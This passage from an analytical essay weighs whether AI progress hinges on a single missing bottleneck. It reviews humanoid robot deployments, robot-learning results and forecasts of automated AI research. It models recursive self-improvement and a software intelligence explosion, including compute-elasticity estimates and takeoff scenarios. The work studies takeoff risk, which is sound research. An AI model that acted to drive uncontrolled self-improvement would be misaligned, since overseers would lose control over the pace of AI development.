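| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

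Many of the robots used for entertainment do paid work. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows one demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. China also has an active rental market for robots that perform at events. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. But customers pay for these shows because they want to see a robot, so the robot doesn't have to be better or cheaper than a human worker.

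Robots bought to collect data are even further from doing ordinary labor. People steer them through tasks so that developers can record the movements and use them to train better models. Data collection accounted for 22% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025, compared with 17% for manufacturing, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. These sales count as robot shipments, but they are an investment in robots that might work later.

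TechNode (2026), by contrast, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half. Much of the difference may come from the term "commercial", which could include rented performers and shop guides. IDC (2026), another research firm, is closer to Counterpoint, reporting that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, with only early pilots in factories and logistics.

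Some Chinese factories have moved past single demonstrations. AgiBot has installed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Galbot announced a successful test at the battery maker CATL in March. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics makers, raised its 2026 target for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about a thousand humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it needed to deliver far more in the second half to meet that target.

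Even if all of the roughly 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in those six months were working full time, they would add little to the more than 600,000 industrial robots that factories now install each year. The numbers are even smaller in the United States, where the company-research site Sacra reports 40 Figure robots at a BMW plant. An earlier model helped produce more than 30,000 cars there, and Figure then redesigned the forearms and wrists, where the electronics had proved unreliable.

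Amazon's robot arms give a better idea of what ordinary paid work demands, even though they are not humanoids. Its Vulcan arm takes products from the highest and lowest compartments of a shelf, so that workers don't have to climb ladders. From January to March 2025 it attempted 5,157 picks and succeeded in 4,690, or 90.9%, according to Huxiu. Software sent about 19% of requests straight to people because it could not plan a way to reach the product. If Vulcan attempted the other 81%, it completed about 73% of all requests. When it fails, another robot carries the entire shelf to a person.

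Machine learning has improved Amazon's robot arms gradually. Robin, which picks up packages, succeeded 92.28% of the time with its older strategy. A model trained on records of real grasps raised this to 93.73%, cutting failures by about a fifth. That gain is valuable in a large warehouse but too small to notice by watching the robot.

### Did the new ingredient produce a jump?

General knowledge from the web made robots much better at working out what an instruction refers to, as in RT-2's toy dinosaur example, and this helped them handle new objects and rooms. But it did not cause a sudden jump in robot labor. More than three years after RT-2, most humanoids are used to entertain audiences, guide visitors or collect data.

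The technical gains have still been broader than those that followed image recognition. One model can now fold laundry, make coffee and assemble boxes, and it can transfer a skill to a different robot arm without being trained for that skill on the new arm. Several abilities improved together, as people who believed in a single bottleneck would have hoped to see after 2015.

It is less clear that web knowledge was what robots had been missing. Figure's earlier Helix 02 started from a vision-language model, as π0.7 did, but Helix 2.5 started from random weights. It learned first from Index alone, then from robot data for the three tasks. So the most striking gain in unfamiliar homes came from records of how people move, and it did not require a vision-language model. This supports Wojciech Zaremba's view in 2021 that robots lacked data.

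The network that scored 9% in Figure's comparison used neither Index nor a vision-language model. A network that started from web knowledge and then learned from the same robot data might have scored well above 9%, but the comparison didn't include one. Helix 02 can't substitute for it, because Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, which suggests that Index can replace much of the local training.

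Collecting such data takes a lot of effort. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes, to build a huge training set of human behavior. Index now gathers about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. Google's seven arms needed about 800 robot hours of grasping practice in 2018, and Index collects that many hours in 23 minutes. However, a recording of a person doesn't show which motor commands a robot should send.

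Figure also measured how the benefit grows with more data. It trained four networks of the same size on different amounts of Index, the largest amount eight times the smallest, and tested how well each predicted movements in recordings it had not trained on. The error fell smoothly as the data increased. Figure used the results from the networks trained on less data to predict the error of the one trained on the most, before training it, and was accurate to within 0.54%. This looks much like the steady curve that language models followed for years.

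As with perplexity in language models, a smooth fall in this error doesn't show when robots will become useful. That could take a long time, because the error measures how well a network copies typical movements, while a robot in a home fails on the unusual ones.

Some developers think robots also need the ability to predict what will happen next. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, argues that vision-language-action models turn images directly into commands without such prediction, which limits how well they generalize. The proposed remedy is a world model, a network that also predicts what the cameras will show after a movement. NVIDIA's DreamZero, with 14 billion weights, works this way. AWS sells computing to robot companies, so it has an interest in larger models, but the idea has some independent support. Physical Intelligence uses a separate world model to generate pictures of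 the next goal for π0.7, such as a half-folded shirt, and these pictures clearly improved its folding on the unfamiliar arms. The pictures were critical when the task was to return food from a microwave to a fridge, the opposite of what its training data showed.

Robots in this trial have therefore improved steadily at many skills and run into new obstacles, with a few gains large enough to look like jumps. They have been slow to move into paid work so far, but the period is short and the best models are less than a year old.

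### Whether rapid growth is near

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence predicted that general-purpose models would "enable a Cambrian explosion of robotics applications", the same comparison Gill Pratt made in 2015. The company's argument is stronger than the analogy. If one model can run many robots and learn a new job from a small amount of extra data, each installation becomes cheaper, and jobs too small to justify custom programming become worth automating. In October 2026 the company began offering its models to outside customers, who can fine-tune them on their own recordings. The customers' results will be a fairer test of the argument than the company's demonstrations.

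Market researchers also expect fast growth. Counterpoint forecasts more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025, and expects service and industrial uses to overtake shows and research within five years. IDC expects more than 510,000 shipments a year by 2030. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 for China alone, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The research firm Omdia thinks annual shipments of advanced robots could pass a million by the early 2030s.

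These numbers are less extreme than they seem. Growing from 50,000 in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030 requires about 79% a year, far below the current rate. Some recent forecasts have also been too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell around 28,000 humanoids in 2026, and makers worldwide, nearly all of them Chinese, shipped 38,000 in nine months. (Morgan Stanley leaves out robots that companies keep for their own use, so the two figures are not fully comparable.)

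The main manufacturers also have substantial income. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, or $300 million, nearly double its revenue for all of 2025. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months. This income lets the manufacturers keep lowering prices and building robots before the robots are good at factory work.

The weakness in this case is that sales to shows, laboratories and data centers for robot training may not lead to sales to employers. Theme parks need only a limited number of robots to perform tea ceremonies. Demand for robots that collect data depends on investors believing the data will produce capable robot workers, so if progress disappoints, this demand could fall just when the makers need other customers. Half a million humanoids a year in 2030 would still be fewer than the industrial robots that factories installed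 in 2025.

In a September 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks argued that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity by copying videos, because videos don't record touch, which human hands depend on. He also warned that a full-size walking robot stores a lot of energy to stay upright and can badly hurt someone if it falls. He expects that successful robots will have wheels and varied grippers, and that people will still call them humanoids. Galbot's new S1, which has two arms on a wheeled base and is designed for heavy factory loads, fits this description.

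Figure's home test counts against the strongest form of Brooks's claim, since recordings of people clearly helped its robots handle cloth. But a robot can handle toys, towels and bedding even if its grip is much too strong or slightly too weak. Opening a stuck jar or washing a wine glass would be a better test of whether a robot can learn to control force from such recordings. Figure has added touch sensors to the fingertips of its latest robot and cameras to the palms, so it evidently doesn't think head cameras are enough.

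Customers who would use humanoids for ordinary labor remain cautious. The warehouse operator GXO has been working with the American robot maker Apptronik since 2024. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the companies will begin a larger round of trials in 2027, covering picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, GXO will install the first ones in North America late that year and up to 1,000 worldwide over four years. GXO has more than 100,000 workers, so even 1,000 robots would equal less than 1% of its workforce.

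## How much the robot record counts against single-bottleneck theories

The argument from robots against single-bottleneck theories has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Around 2015, informed people named vision as the main thing robots lacked.
2. Researchers then largely supplied it.
3. No sudden, broad jump in robot work followed.
4. People pick out today's supposed last obstacle in much the same way as they picked out vision.
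5. So today's obstacle is probably not the last one either.

Vision was a popular explanation for the lack of robot labor, but nobody prominent had based a theory on it. Teams at the 2015 picking contest rated perception as the hardest part. But Gill Pratt listed eight technologies, Frey and Osborne also counted manipulation as an obstacle, and Rodney Brooks doubted that image labels would help a robot much.

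Image recognition worked on well-framed photographs years before it worked on household objects, so household robots have had usable vision for less time than it seems. Picking robots are better evidence against single-bottleneck theories because they could already recognize most of their products. In 2017, perfect recognition would have raised the success rate of one such robot, Cartman, only from 72% to 77%.

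It is well established that factory robot installations did not jump after image recognition was solved, but kept growing at about 9% a year. It is less certain that there was no jump in the last two or three years, when humanoid shipments multiplied from a small base and Waymo's rides grew 25-fold in two years. But Waymo's growth followed a decade of work on rare failures, so better image labeling alone can't explain it.

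The conclusion depends mostly on comparing vision with today's obstacles, and one case is not enough to support it. A critic of single-bottleneck theories also has to consider other abilities that people once thought decisive, such as common sense and reasoning, and work out what repeated disappointments imply about the next candidate.

### Why the same disappointments can point two ways

Suppose four named obstacles have fallen without a jump. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone. If it has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

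(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any obstacle has been solved, this gives a 1 in 2 chance that the first one is the last. After four have been solved and none was the last (s = 0, n = 4), the chance that the next one is the last is 1 in 6.

Suppose instead that the number of obstacles is fixed and equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. The chance that the first obstacle is the last is then 1 in 10. If four are overcome without a jump, the number must be between 5 and 10, so the chance that the fifth is the last is again 1 in 6, but this time the disappointments have raised it from 1 in 10.

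| Obstacles fallen without a jump | Chance that the next is the last, by Laplace's rule | The same chance, with a fixed number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| 6 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 1 in 11 | certain |

After four disappointments, the two models give the same chance that the next obstacle is the last, but they differ on how many could remain. Laplace's rule gives a 45% chance that more than six remain, which is impossible if the total is a fixed number from 1 to 10, because four have already been cleared.

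Both are the same calculation with different starting beliefs. If N is the total number of obstacles and k have fallen, the chance that the next is the last is

P(N = k + 1) / P(N > k)

This gives Laplace's rule if the starting probability of exactly n obstacles is 1 / (n × (n + 1)), which is 1/2 for one obstacle, 1/6 for two and 1/12 for three. Someone with these beliefs thinks there are probably only one or a few obstacles, but allows for a very large number. Each disappointment rules out the smallest number still possible and makes the larger ones more likely. The other model allows at most ten obstacles, so each disappointment leaves fewer that could remain.

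The choice between them therefore depends on whether anything limits the number of obstacles. A mechanic repairing a locomotive can cross parts off a list, but with a machine nobody has built before, the list may grow as the work goes on. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from about 2023, argues that driverless cars were a problem of this kind. Engineers can't learn how a car copes with windblown trash until it can stay in its lane, and the car can't drive enough miles to meet many fire crews until it copes with trash. One Cruise car stopped in wet concrete, and the blogger knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

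Robot developers' lists of unsolved problems have grown in a similar way. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* reports that vision-language-action models do badly at tasks that need even a very short memory, a problem few people worried about when robots couldn't locate objects. It also recommends touch sensors for grasping unfamiliar objects. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the speakers discuss whether robots have the sensors to collect training data about touch.

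But a list of problems can also shrink faster than expected. The same blogger thought human-level AI was probably decades away, partly because language models could not do extended work that requires revision. AI agents now do such work for hours at a time. Waymo also removed its drivers despite the long list of driving problems. The human brain is another reason to expect the list to be finite, since evolution produced a general intelligence with a finite number of parts.

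Both models also assume that some last obstacle exists and that removing it will cause a jump. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied searches for something that may not be there. In their example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, or 10% for each of its eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the next one has risen to about 17%, but the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 67%.

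Suppose a theorist has a list of equally likely candidates for the missing piece, and the first four disappoint. The theorist should then consider the next candidate more likely to be the missing piece, but should also be more doubtful that any candidate on the list is. People find this hard to work out, according to *Hope Function*, which applies the problem to someone who checks every year whether AI has been created. In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), someone asked when years without a takeoff should start to lower the estimate for the next decade, and a commenter pointed to the same mathematics.

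The number of disappointments also depends partly on how we count. Vision can count as one obstacle, or labeling, locating objects and judging distance can each count as one. Going from two disappointments to eight lowers the next candidate's chance from 1 in 4 to 1 in 10 by Laplace's rule, but raises it from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2 if the number of obstacles is fixed at ten. Splitting the cases more finely may therefore weaken a critic's argument against single-bottleneck theories, even if the critic does it to strengthen that argument.

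Choosing only disappointments also biases the count. AlexNet removed a bottleneck in image labeling, and error rates dropped sharply. If that counts as a jump, one of the five cases is a success, and Laplace's rule gives the next candidate a 2 in 7 chance of success. But the jump was in only one ability, so whether to include it depends on how broad a jump the theory predicts. For an AI takeoff, the record will contain only disappointments until the takeoff happens, whether that is next year or in a century.

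### One new capability every three years

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil ran the forecasting group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They estimate how fast obstacles have been overcome instead of asking which one is the last. They explained their reasoning in an April 2025 interview with Patel, an investor in Mechanize.

Besiroglu counted about three major new capabilities over the previous ten years: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning together with coding and perhaps math. That is roughly one every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in the computing used to train the largest models. He suggested AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act autonomously, and understand images and other inputs as fully as people do.

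At one every three years, these three capabilities would arrive by about 2034. But Erdil did not expect AI to be able to do literally every remote job until around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it perhaps five years sooner. One reason is that the amount of computing can't keep growing at the same rate. The largest models already used one to ten billion times as much computing as AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu saw room for another factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before AI would take a sizable share of world output. If each new capability needs a thousandfold increase, that is enough for about one more.

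A count of three is a weak basis for a forecast, and it depends on how Besiroglu groups the achievements. He treats chess, Go and the video game Dota as one capability. Someone who counted coding and mathematics separately would calculate a faster pace.

Patel objected that the latest steps had taken little computing, about 1% more to turn a language model into a chatbot and a small share to teach it to reason. He suggested that language models might therefore be the big missing piece, with only small additions left. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only because of what developers had already built. Someone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of training data and much cheaper ways to run the model. The final repair to the five-part machine described earlier looks decisive for the same reason.

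Erdil said that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games without human examples, had also impressed people as a possible basis for general intelligence. Its approach did not work very well when researchers applied it to mathematics and other fields. Besiroglu also thought that better reasoning alone would not transform the economy. He compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", which leaves out the accompanying changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

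Some of what they said is already out of date. Erdil complained that he couldn't ask Anthropic's Claude to pick up a cup, but robots now follow such instructions in unfamiliar rooms, though unreliably. He also said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical idea that was even slightly interesting to mathematicians, but AI has since proved conjectures that they had failed to settle. Other expectations held up better. He thought AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, and the personal agents on sale in late 2026 can browse the web and make purchases.

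Long tasks are the best test of the predicted pace of one new ability every three years. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) mentions results from METR, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. By February 2026 the best models could handle tasks that take people up to 14 hours, though METR's tests had become almost too easy to give a precise figure. In late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The ability to do long tasks, which is on Besiroglu's list, has therefore largely arrived in software within about a year and a half, faster than predicted.

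But he had asked for more than success in software. He said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a newly released game and play it to the end without guides. Annual revenue of $500 billion at OpenAI would also have persuaded him, but $100 billion would not. The forecast dates of 2040 and 2045 are still far off, and many jobs still need people even though agents can do much of the work. The progress since April 2025 makes those dates look too late, but it fits the idea that new capabilities arrive one after another and that other obstacles remain after each one.

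### Whether vision was the wrong test

The missing gear in Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory was a part of general intelligence, and he never said it was vision. Someone who shares his view can accept the whole robot record and still keep that view. The more likely they had thought vision was to be the missing gear, the more confidence they should lose.

Let p be their confidence that one missing piece will cause a jump, and v the chance they gave vision of being that piece if the theory is true. After vision arrives without a jump, their confidence should be

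p × (1 − v) / (1 − p × v)

If p is 50% and v is 90%, confidence in the theory should drop to 9%. If v is only 10%, confidence should drop only to 47%. The robot record is therefore strong evidence that vision was not the missing piece, but very weak evidence against the claim that some piece is missing.

Theorists who name more candidates for the bottleneck risk losing more confidence in their theory. Suppose they are 50% confident that there is a single bottleneck and, if there is, 80% confident that it is one of four obstacles. If all four are solved and robot labor still doesn't arrive, their confidence in the theory should fall to 17%. Theorists who name no candidates don't have to lower their confidence, but they also have no particular reason to expect the next celebrated breakthrough to be the decisive one.

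A different defense is that people mistook the 2012 breakthrough for an advance in image recognition alone. AlexNet showed what a large network could learn from many examples on fast chips, and labeling images was just an early use. The same method later produced programs that play Go, write fluent text and code, and prove theorems. On this view, researchers had found something like a deep secret, and robots were among the last to benefit because nobody had recorded the data they needed.

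This defense is largely right. Learned networks far outperformed older methods in one field after another, and language models gained abilities that nobody had trained separately. Much of the remaining work was adding computing power. A critic who looks only at robots will miss these results, which are what one would expect from a deep secret.

But the gains came too slowly for a fast takeoff. ChatGPT appeared ten years after AlexNet. The computing used for the largest models grew by a factor of one billion to ten billion between 2012 and 2025, doubling about every five months. Developers also had to invent the transformer, gather text from much of the web and learn to train models on human feedback. A field's most important discovery can still need a decade of other work before it has its full effect.

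### A general AI at the controls

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks robots may not need their own series of breakthroughs (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He says economists expect people to develop good robot software, while many AI researchers expect powerful AIs to develop it. Byrnes instead thinks that "future powerful AI will already be a good robotics algorithm". A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by practicing for a few hours, and he expects a truly general AI to do the same. He includes this ability in his definition of AGI in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*.

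Byrnes believes intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that today's language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeated units that all learn in roughly the same way. One brain design, built from a fairly small genome, can learn to see, move, do science and run companies. He thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human text, so they need huge amounts of data and effort to achieve less than the brain does.

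Byrnes guesses that once a system with this core does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people in essentially every field. He thinks the whole change from seemingly irrelevant research to superintelligence would take two years at most, and could happen without AI improving itself.

If he is right, the problems with grasping, reliability and integration all result from the same missing ability to learn, though they may look separate. Patel argues much the same about learning on the job. Engineers who worked around each problem separately would then make slow, uneven progress, as they have since 2015. It is therefore hard to tell from the robot record whether there are many independent obstacles or one deep obstacle that causes many problems.

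Teleoperation gives Byrnes some support, because people have used simple robot arms to tidy rooms that no robot of the time could tidy alone. The robot maker Sanctuary AI says in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that a person controls the robot in most of the videos in its series "Robots Doing Stuff". For many chores, then, existing robot hardware would be enough if the AI controlling it were better. Current models have a little of a human operator's skill, as Physical Intelligence's π0.7 showed by folding shirts with unfamiliar arms.

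Even an AI that could steer any robot would be limited by the number of robots. Makers shipped roughly 54,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 to September 2026. If an AI steered all of them around the clock, as skillfully as a person works, they would do the work of about 230,000 people with 40-hour weeks, which is less than a sixth of Amazon's workforce. Going from 54,000 robots to 100 million takes about 11 doublings, or about 11 years if the number doubles every year and just under three years if it doubles every three months.

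Byrnes expects growth far beyond anything in economic history. He imagines automated factories that build copies of themselves from common materials and sunlight, and points out that cyanobacteria already do this and can double in a day. Bacteria show that physics allows such growth, but a factory that makes robots also needs motors, chips and metals, each with its own supply chain.

Better hands would also take time to develop. Inference Magazine describes work funded by ARIA, a British research agency, on artificial muscles, materials that conduct more electricity when pressed, and clutches that let several joints share one gearbox. A very capable AI could suggest where to place touch sensors and narrow the search for materials. But unless simulations became much more accurate, someone would still have to check whether a material survives a month of heavy use.

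These limits apply to physical work and would not necessarily slow a takeoff in ability, because an AI could become far better than people at research while robots were still scarce. A shortage of robots is a good reason to doubt that most manual work would disappear within months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could improve that fast.

The existence of the simple core is more doubtful. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be very profitable. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat from 2025 and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He argues that a simple answer may take a long time to find, citing the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a clear framework.

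A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that if language models stall, we are not "necessarily one simple insight away" from a better method. Another noted that several newer network designs match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. A third replied that all these designs may share a weakness that a different approach would avoid. The brain shows that some other method works, but not that researchers will find it soon or all at once.

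In February 2026, Byrnes said he had never made a firm prediction about language models but would probably have been surprised by how powerful they had become. He still expected them to fail at the kind of learning in which people spend years building new concepts on top of other new concepts. For example, he did not think that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, without new human data, would develop science and technology as humanity has.

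His theory is hard to test with famous breakthroughs, because he expects the decisive research to look like work on toy models until shortly before it succeeds. But current AI could still provide evidence against it by acquiring, one by one, the abilities he thinks require the missing core. Developers could test one such ability by giving a model a few hours of practice with an unfamiliar robot, then comparing it with a person who had the same practice.

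### The missing feedback loop

Image labeling doesn't feed back into AI research, so the robot record didn't test Yudkowsky's main argument for a fast takeoff, recursive self-improvement. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about "reinvestable returns on cognitive investments", according to the summary in *New report*. The phrase covers how much an improvement in thinking yields, whether an AI can use the gain to improve itself further, and whether the process then dies out or grows.

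In a simple version, each improvement leads to another one k times as large. If k is less than 1, the total gain from an improvement of size 1 is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

Suppose each improvement leads to a further improvement k times as large. If k is 0.5, the total is twice the original improvement, and if k is 0.9, it is ten times as large. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. For image classification k was close to zero, so we can't use its history to tell whether k for AI research is 0.5 or 1.1.

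Robots did have feedback loops, though weaker ones. Pratt expected robots to share their experience, so that each robot's work would improve all the others. Driverless cars work partly this way, since driving reveals rare faults that engineers can then fix across the whole fleet. The cars have improved steadily rather than explosively, because each remaining fault takes more driving to find. A feedback loop alone is therefore not enough for a fast takeoff.

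The comparison between robotics and AI research is limited, because software experiments don't need a person to reset a room or repair a robot's broken finger. But they do need computing power, and Erdil told Patel that having more of it, which allows more and larger experiments, had been very important to progress in AI software. He expected the need for computing power to limit automated researchers too.

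## Automated AI research as the current candidate, 2025 to 2026

People now most often name AI research as the ability that would trigger a fast takeoff. If AI systems could do the work of the people who design and train them, each better system would help build the next. In a proposed feedback loop called a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI software ever faster without needing more hardware. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

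AI research has advantages that vision lacked. The work is digital, so it needs no robot hardware, and a company can run thousands of copies of the same model. Many results are quick to check, because code either runs or crashes and a small network can finish training within hours. Most importantly, the research can improve the AI that does it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives an early example. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

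Some results are slow to check, though. Researchers may learn whether an idea helps the largest models only after an expensive training run. Long arguments also take time to check. OpenAI released a set of AI-produced mathematical results on October 6, 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

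### Learning on the job as a rival candidate

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. This ability is also called continual learning, because a system that had it would keep learning after its developers finished training it. Today's models can take notes and reread them, but they don't build up skill over months as an employee does. In a June 2025 essay, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written advice. No student would learn to play this way, however good the advice was.

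Patel, who did most to popularize continual learning as the candidate bottleneck, wrote then that solving it would suddenly make AI models far more valuable. Copies of one model could work in many jobs at once and pool what they learned, which might make it superhuman even if nobody improved its algorithms further. Within six months, by December, he expected gradual improvement instead.

The two candidates overlap. An AI that forgets what it learned from last month's experiments will be a poor researcher, so automating research may require continual learning. Or partly automated research may come first and produce continual learning. If takeoff requires both abilities and neither can make up for the other, the first to arrive will disappoint people, as vision did.

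### Thinking and computing power

The main dispute about a software intelligence explosion is whether limited computing power would hold it back. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and such an explosion by definition uses only the chips that already exist. A million automated researchers might therefore produce ideas much faster than they could test them.

Economists describe such situations with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing per unit of thinking. With equal weights, the standard formula is

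output = (½ × thinking^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × computing^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both inputs start at 1, so output starts at 1 as well. For an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to

output = 2 / (1/thinking + 1/computing)

If computing stays at 1 and thinking rises to 10, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. As thinking grows without limit, the 0.1 shrinks toward zero and output approaches 2, so an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would at most double the pace of research. Output has no such ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or more.

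| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

The choice of elasticity matters fairly little at first. Ten times as much thinking makes research 1.8 to 4.6 times faster across the rows. With a thousand times as much, the speedup ranges from 2 to 330 times, so we can't infer much about how far the process would go from early measurements of how much AI helps researchers.

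Even without a ceiling, progress can fade because new ideas get harder to find. In the model that Whitfill and Wu use, the quality of algorithms A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is the research output from the formula above and θ is a constant. φ measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and λ is at most 1 because doubling research effort usually gives less than twice the results. Once AI does all the thinking, better algorithms mean more or faster thinking, so thinking grows in proportion to A.

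For example, let φ be 0.5 and λ be 0.8. If thinking can easily replace computing, F grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(0.5 + 0.8 − 1), or A^0.3. Each tenfold improvement in the algorithms then doubles the growth rate, so progress explodes. If the elasticity is below 1, F soon reaches its ceiling, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.5 − 1), or A^(−0.5). Each tenfold improvement then cuts the growth rate to about a third of its previous value, so growth dies away.

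When thinking can replace computing, the condition for an explosion is r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1. In the example, r is 1.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, based on historical data. If these limited data are a good guide, diminishing returns alone would not prevent an explosion, and the dispute is mostly about σ.

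*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible constraints besides computing for experiments: human labor for the tasks AI can't do, chips for running the AI researchers, chips for training new models, and data. Relieving one constraint makes the next one matter more.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. They collected data on staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how strongly the companies shifted from people to computing as computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

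Their other calculation counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, because as the largest models grow, experiments may have to grow too to be informative about them. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking and large experiments have to come in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

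The results conflict because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a calculation of fixed size costs a tenth as much, but an experiment 1% as large as the biggest run costs ten times as much. When the companies' spending is measured in raw computing, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, which suggests that computing was replacing people. When the same spending is measured in large experiments, they were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

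Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The companies may also have bought chips because larger models kept working better, regardless of price changes.

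The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu priced computing. In one check, a different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their checks' results as qualitatively similar, but the lower estimate implies a ceiling that the higher one doesn't. With equal weights, that ceiling would be around 300 times the starting pace, so it would limit only the late stages of an explosion.

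### Forethought's reply to the computing objection

Tom Davidson had answered the computing objection a few months before their paper, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He was replying to Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing and argued that at this value a software explosion would stop before making AI software even ten times more efficient.

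Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide, because the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but factories have no obvious equivalent.

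He also thinks a low ceiling is implausible in itself. With abundant thinking, a laboratory could end failing experiments early, design better ones and make every part of its software more efficient. If algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips, which challenges the assumption that one essential input stays fixed.

The reply to that point is that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, which is the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Davidson had anticipated this reply. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he says it did not.

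This is a good argument against the claim that large experiments and thinking must come in fixed proportions. His claim that the number of these experiments fell, if correct, also undermines Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number stayed constant. But companies were hiring many more researchers and buying far more computing over the same decade, which may have hidden a slowdown. The history also can't show whether experiments could keep shrinking, relative to the largest models, during much faster growth.

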